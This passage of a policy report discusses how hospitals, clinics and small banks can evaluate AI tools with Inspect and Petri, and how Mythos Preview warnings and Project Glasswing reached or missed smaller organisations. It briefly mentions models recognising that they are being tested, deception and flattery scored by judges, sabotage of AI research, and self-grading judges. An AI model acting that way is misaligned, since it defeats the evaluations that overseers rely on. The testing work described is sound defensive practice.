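1. Put 300 reports in a spreadsheet, with the correct follow-up date beside each one.
2. Write a solver that sends each report through the whole tool. A solver that called only the model would leave out the hospital's guidelines and instructions.
3. Choose a scorer, such as simple matching for dates or an LLM judge for omissions.
4. Run a few reports to find mistakes in the set-up, then run the rest.
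5. Read the log, which records the input, the answer and the score for every report.

Inspect's standard LLM judge is the model under test unless the user names another model, so the model could mark its own mistakes as correct. AISI's example avoids this by using a Google model to grade an OpenAI one, and the hospital should do something similar.

If the hospital lets its tool book appointments, it can test the tool in a sandbox and limit the messages, time and cost of each test. A second model can then scan the transcripts for refusals, signs that the tool recognised the test, or faults in the test environment. A scan for access to outside systems might have revealed Anthropic's break-ins within days instead of months.

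AISI's simplest examples are about 20 lines of Python, and connecting Inspect to a hospital's records system would take much more code. A coding agent can write some of it, but someone has to check that the code tests the right thing. For example, a test that accidentally included the booked appointments would run without errors and give a useless result.

In June 2026 AISI added its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and working methods behind its tests. Users can adopt any of the playbook's five layers separately.

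| Layer | What it covers | Would the hospital need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Writing tests that others can repeat and compare | Yes |
| Isolate | Containing a test according to its risk | Once the tool can take actions |
| Connect | Recording staff's requests to model providers and controlling the cost | Perhaps, if several teams use models |
| Run | The machines, data and computing power that researchers work with | Only partly, since it has its own systems |
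| Scale | Running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers | No |

Professional evaluators value Inspect. Apollo Research dropped its own software after a three-month trial, METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments' institutes also use it. More than 240 people have contributed to the code, but this doesn't show how many hospitals or banks use Inspect, since they could do so without contributing. AISI doesn't name any hospitals, banks or utilities among Inspect's users.

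The ready-made tests have a similar limitation. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200, mostly of general abilities such as coding, reasoning and knowledge. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* states that the London non-profit now maintains the collection and accepts code only from approved contributors, but others can add a listing that points to their own test. A large hospital could therefore publish 300 invented letters with the correct dates, and every other hospital with a programmer could use them. This would help hospitals far more than another general benchmark.

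### Petri and its move to a non-profit

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing how models behave. According to The Decoder, it is built on Inspect, and Anthropic first tried it on 14 leading models. The user describes a situation to explore. An "auditor" model then plays the users and tools in a simulated conversation with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or flattery.

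A hospital with a chatbot for junior doctors could have the auditor play a doctor who insists three times on the wrong dose, and see whether the chatbot gives in. Anthropic says testing an idea like this takes only minutes of hands-on work. Checking the judge's scores would take longer, and a pharmacist would have to decide which answers were dangerous.

Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit, so that people would see the tool's results as independent of any laboratory. Anthropic uses Petri to assess each new Claude model, and AISI made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Both are expert users, so their use of Petri is not evidence that a hospital could run it.

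The third version should suit deployers better. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use, mainly to make it harder for the model to recognise a test. For a hospital, this also makes the test closer to its actual product. Petri would still be less useful for the report-summarising tool than for a chatbot, because the tool has no conversations.

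### How the warning about Mythos reached the banks

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. On 7 April US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of large banks about it at a meeting in Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Wall Street banks then began testing Mythos on their own systems, as Insider.gr's *ΒοΕ* reports.

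In the UK, AISI had already tested the model. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reports that, according to the minister Kanishka Narayan, it was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. The Bank of England, the FCA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre held talks about the risks. CMORG, a standing group in which the authorities and the industry prepare for disruption, took up the matter with financial firms.

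On 22 April CMORG's chairs said that the industry was "prepared for these developments", according to CNA's *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others, says BoE co-chaired group*. They also encouraged firms to use AI in their defences and to read guidance from the industry's international information-sharing centre. One of the two chairs is UK Finance, the banks' trade association, so the reassurance came partly from the industry itself. A month later, *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* warned that firms that had neglected basic security were likely to become more exposed. Both judgements could be right if a few large banks are ready and many smaller firms are not.

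The Mythos briefings show that a warning can reach big banks within days when regulators already know whom to call. It is less clear how much the banks learned from AISI's test. Narayan said the government had "taken action" on the findings, but a bank's security team would need to know which kinds of attack worked and which defences slowed the model.

Small banks depend more on written guidance and on visits from examiners. Senator Elizabeth Warren claimed in a letter to Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that cuts to the number of US bank examiners were making the financial system more vulnerable. The letter is political and Warren is a critic of the administration, but the concern is reasonable, because an examiner who visits twenty small banks can explain the same warning to each and find out which of them ignored it.

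Regulators could also spare small banks some of the work. According to Raconteur's *UK Regulators and Banks to Hold Urgent Meeting*, the UK government was considering standard tests for the AI models that banks use, after the Bank of England warned that voluntary monitoring was not frequent or systematic enough. One test of a widely used model could serve hundreds of banks, although each would still have to test its own application.

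UK law also lets the authorities oversee suppliers that the financial system depends on, once the Treasury names them as critical. As of April, the Treasury had not named any major AI or cloud company, which frustrated the Commons Treasury Committee. A minister told the committee she expected the first decisions in 2026, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*.

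### What Project Glasswing gave, and to whom

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme so that defenders could find and repair flaws before other companies released equally capable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners, which were mostly technology and security companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

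Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. These are the company's own figures, but it gives a more detailed breakdown for open-source software. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 deserved the rating. So about 9% were false alarms, and another 28% were real but less severe than the model had rated them.

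Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the open-source software, who had repaired 75 of them, or about 14%. Many of the reports were recent, and some repairs may have gone uncounted. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the new group included organisations in power, water and healthcare, which the first group had barely covered. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than an attack on a small hospital would.

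Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had access, at most 0.1% of that number. Anthropic had good reason to be careful, because it lacked safeguards strong enough for a public release and knew of no other developer that had them. Each new partner also increases the risk of outsiders gaining access. In April, Anthropic was already investigating a report that outsiders had reached Mythos through one of its suppliers.

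### Who was left out

Hospital technology chiefs noticed in April that healthcare seemed to be missing from the list. Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida told Becker's Hospital Review (*Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*) that hospitals rely heavily on other companies' software and old systems, can't easily switch them off for updates, and often have little money for advanced security tools. Small US banks also worried about defending themselves while large banks got an early look at the model, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*.

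A small hospital might not gain much from access to the model. At the programme's price of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, a scan that read 200 million tokens and wrote 20 million would cost $7,500. The hospital would then need engineers to decide which findings were real, and it usually can't repair a supplier's software. If the supplier of a patient-record system has 400 hospital customers, giving the supplier access could protect all of them.

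Repairs help a hospital only if they reach it and someone installs them. UNC Health, in North Carolina, was planning extra maintenance periods to install its suppliers' updates sooner. A rural hospital with two IT staff may have nobody available at night to install them. Some old medical systems will never get a repair because their makers no longer support them, so the hospital has to separate them from the rest of its network.

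Partners can also share what they learn without sharing the model. Anthropic at first required them to sign confidentiality agreements, but later let them tell other organisations about their findings. It also offers qualifying customers' security teams the instructions and harness it developed with partners, for use with models already on sale. A hospital without a security team can't use these either, but its supplier probably can.

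In the United States, the executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells federal agencies to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". It also tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to confirm software flaws, decide which are most urgent and coordinate the distribution of repairs. A short list of urgent repairs would be more useful to a small bank than access to Mythos.

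The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), the small banks' trade association, welcomed the order, but afterwards it still expressed only "hope" that its members would get equitable access to federal help, according to Independent Banker's *ICBA offering community bank AI perspective at Senate hearing*. ICBA reports that it had also approached members of Glasswing and set up an AI task force of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states to work out practical steps. A trade association can read a technical warning once and explain it to thousands of members, if it has someone who understands the warning.

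### Testing alongside a regulator

In the UK, the FCA lets selected firms test AI applications under real conditions with its support. The first group included Lloyds Banking Group, NatWest and the online bank Monzo, and the second included Barclays, Experian and UBS. Computer Weekly's *More finance firms join FCA’s AI testing initiative* lists investment support, explanations of credit scores, payments by AI agents and the detection of money laundering among the second group's uses. Advai, a private testing firm, is the FCA's technical partner, so the regulator did not have to build all the expertise itself.

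The programme helps the regulator as well as the firms. If FCA staff watch an agent make payments for real customers, they can learn which controls fail before they write guidance about them. The firms can find out early what would worry the regulator.

The programme's well-known participants are not evidence that it makes AI safer. The FCA planned to publish a report on good and poor practice in 2026. If the report describes failures in enough detail for others to test for them, a small lender could benefit without taking part. Singapore's pilot set a useful example by publishing its testers' methods.

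The FCA's programme is for firms that have already developed an AI application and are ready to use it. This makes sense for live tests, but it favours firms with their own technical staff. A small lender that buys a finished product would learn more if its vendor took part. In 2024 the MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, set up the AI Airlock, a programme for medical AI. The hospital's tool might belong there if it counts as a medical device.

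### Certifying private testers

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help build a market of trusted British testing firms. AISI would keep developing Inspect, so that new firms could start with free software and hire people who already know how to use it. It would also help set the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, where Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the UK needs domestic testers. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) could then certify firms that met those requirements. This would give government departments a list of suitable suppliers, which private customers could also use.

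The proposal would help a hospital manager who can't tell a good testing firm from a bad one, but certifying a firm does not certify the products it tests. A certified firm can find that a tool fails, or run a test too narrow to cover the hospital's main risk. It may also be excellent at attacking chatbots but know nothing about radiology. A useful certificate would therefore state which fields and kinds of test it covers.

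Few small clinics could afford their own test. If a vendor paid for a 150-hour test, like Tookitaki's in the Singapore pilot, and sold the product to 300 clinics, that would be half an hour of testing per clinic. But the vendor would be choosing and paying its own examiner, so clinics should be able to read the full results, including failures.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government calculation that the UK's assurance industry, which now adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. That is a reason for a government to take an interest, but it isn't evidence that the tests would find faults, because a market can grow quickly when firms sell certificates that are easy to get.

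They also warn that AISI must not overstretch its technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset. They would not want it to fund research or lead the government's own use of AI, for instance. Their plan carries some of the same risk. If ten experts each spent one day a week helping to set requirements for testing firms, AISI would lose the equivalent of two full-time testers. Doing fewer tests before release would free some time, as they point out, but the staff also keep their knowledge up to date by running those tests, and people who last examined a frontier model two years ago would be unlikely to write useful requirements.

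AISI could limit the burden by writing the technical requirements and leaving the inspections to UKAS and the sector regulators. Even this would go beyond its present job as a security research body, so ministers would have to widen its role.

### What an organisation without specialists can use

Many small organisations get AI without deciding to adopt it, because a supplier adds it to software they already have. ICBA made this point to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Community banks may inherit the risks of a model they did not choose and whose workings they cannot examine. ICBA also wants regulators to accept that a bank may limit its use of AI, or refuse it, when the costs and risks outweigh the benefits.

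These banks need standards for their suppliers more than they need a testing tool. In *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026), community bank executives said regulators should set such standards. TCM Bank's *Guidance on AI agent systems must reflect the realities of community banking* reports that ICBA asked NIST, the US standards agency, to recommend tight default limits for AI agents, clear responsibility among suppliers, and a way to identify each agent and the person who approved its powers. A bank with no AI specialist would be safer from the first day if suppliers shipped agents with tight limits switched on.

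Some free guides are written for non-specialists. The Center for Internet Security's *AI Playbooks for SLTT Cybersecurity Leaders* gives US state and local governments templates for assessing AI risks and buying AI products. Idaho National Laboratory's *Welcome to COGNITO* takes electricity grid operators, including small cooperatives, through five steps from a first assessment to putting AI into use. Guides like these can help buyers remember to ask suppliers important questions, but buyers need another way to check whether the answers are true.

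The clinic with three doctors can run a small test itself. Suppose it makes up 20 letters, some with a follow-up on the second page and some with no follow-up, and runs them through the tool. At three minutes each, checking the results takes an hour. If a fault affects one letter in five, the clinic has about a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. If it affects one letter in a hundred, the chance is only 18%. An hour's work can therefore show that a new version is badly broken, but finding rarer mistakes takes a much larger test.

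A regional health body could run the larger test for all its clinics. With one programmer and some help from clinicians, it could keep 1,000 letters in Inspect and test the model on them whenever the supplier changed it. It could then send each clinic a short message, such as "read the second page yourself until the supplier installs version 4.2". Clinics could follow that instruction without knowing how Inspect works. They could also report errors they find to the same team, which would notice if six clinics described the same fault in a week.

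Someone at the clinic still has to read the message, and the clinic may check its shared inbox no more often than Services Australia did. The clinic should give its supplier and the health body the names of one person who receives warnings and another who covers holidays. Both people should know how to switch the tool off.
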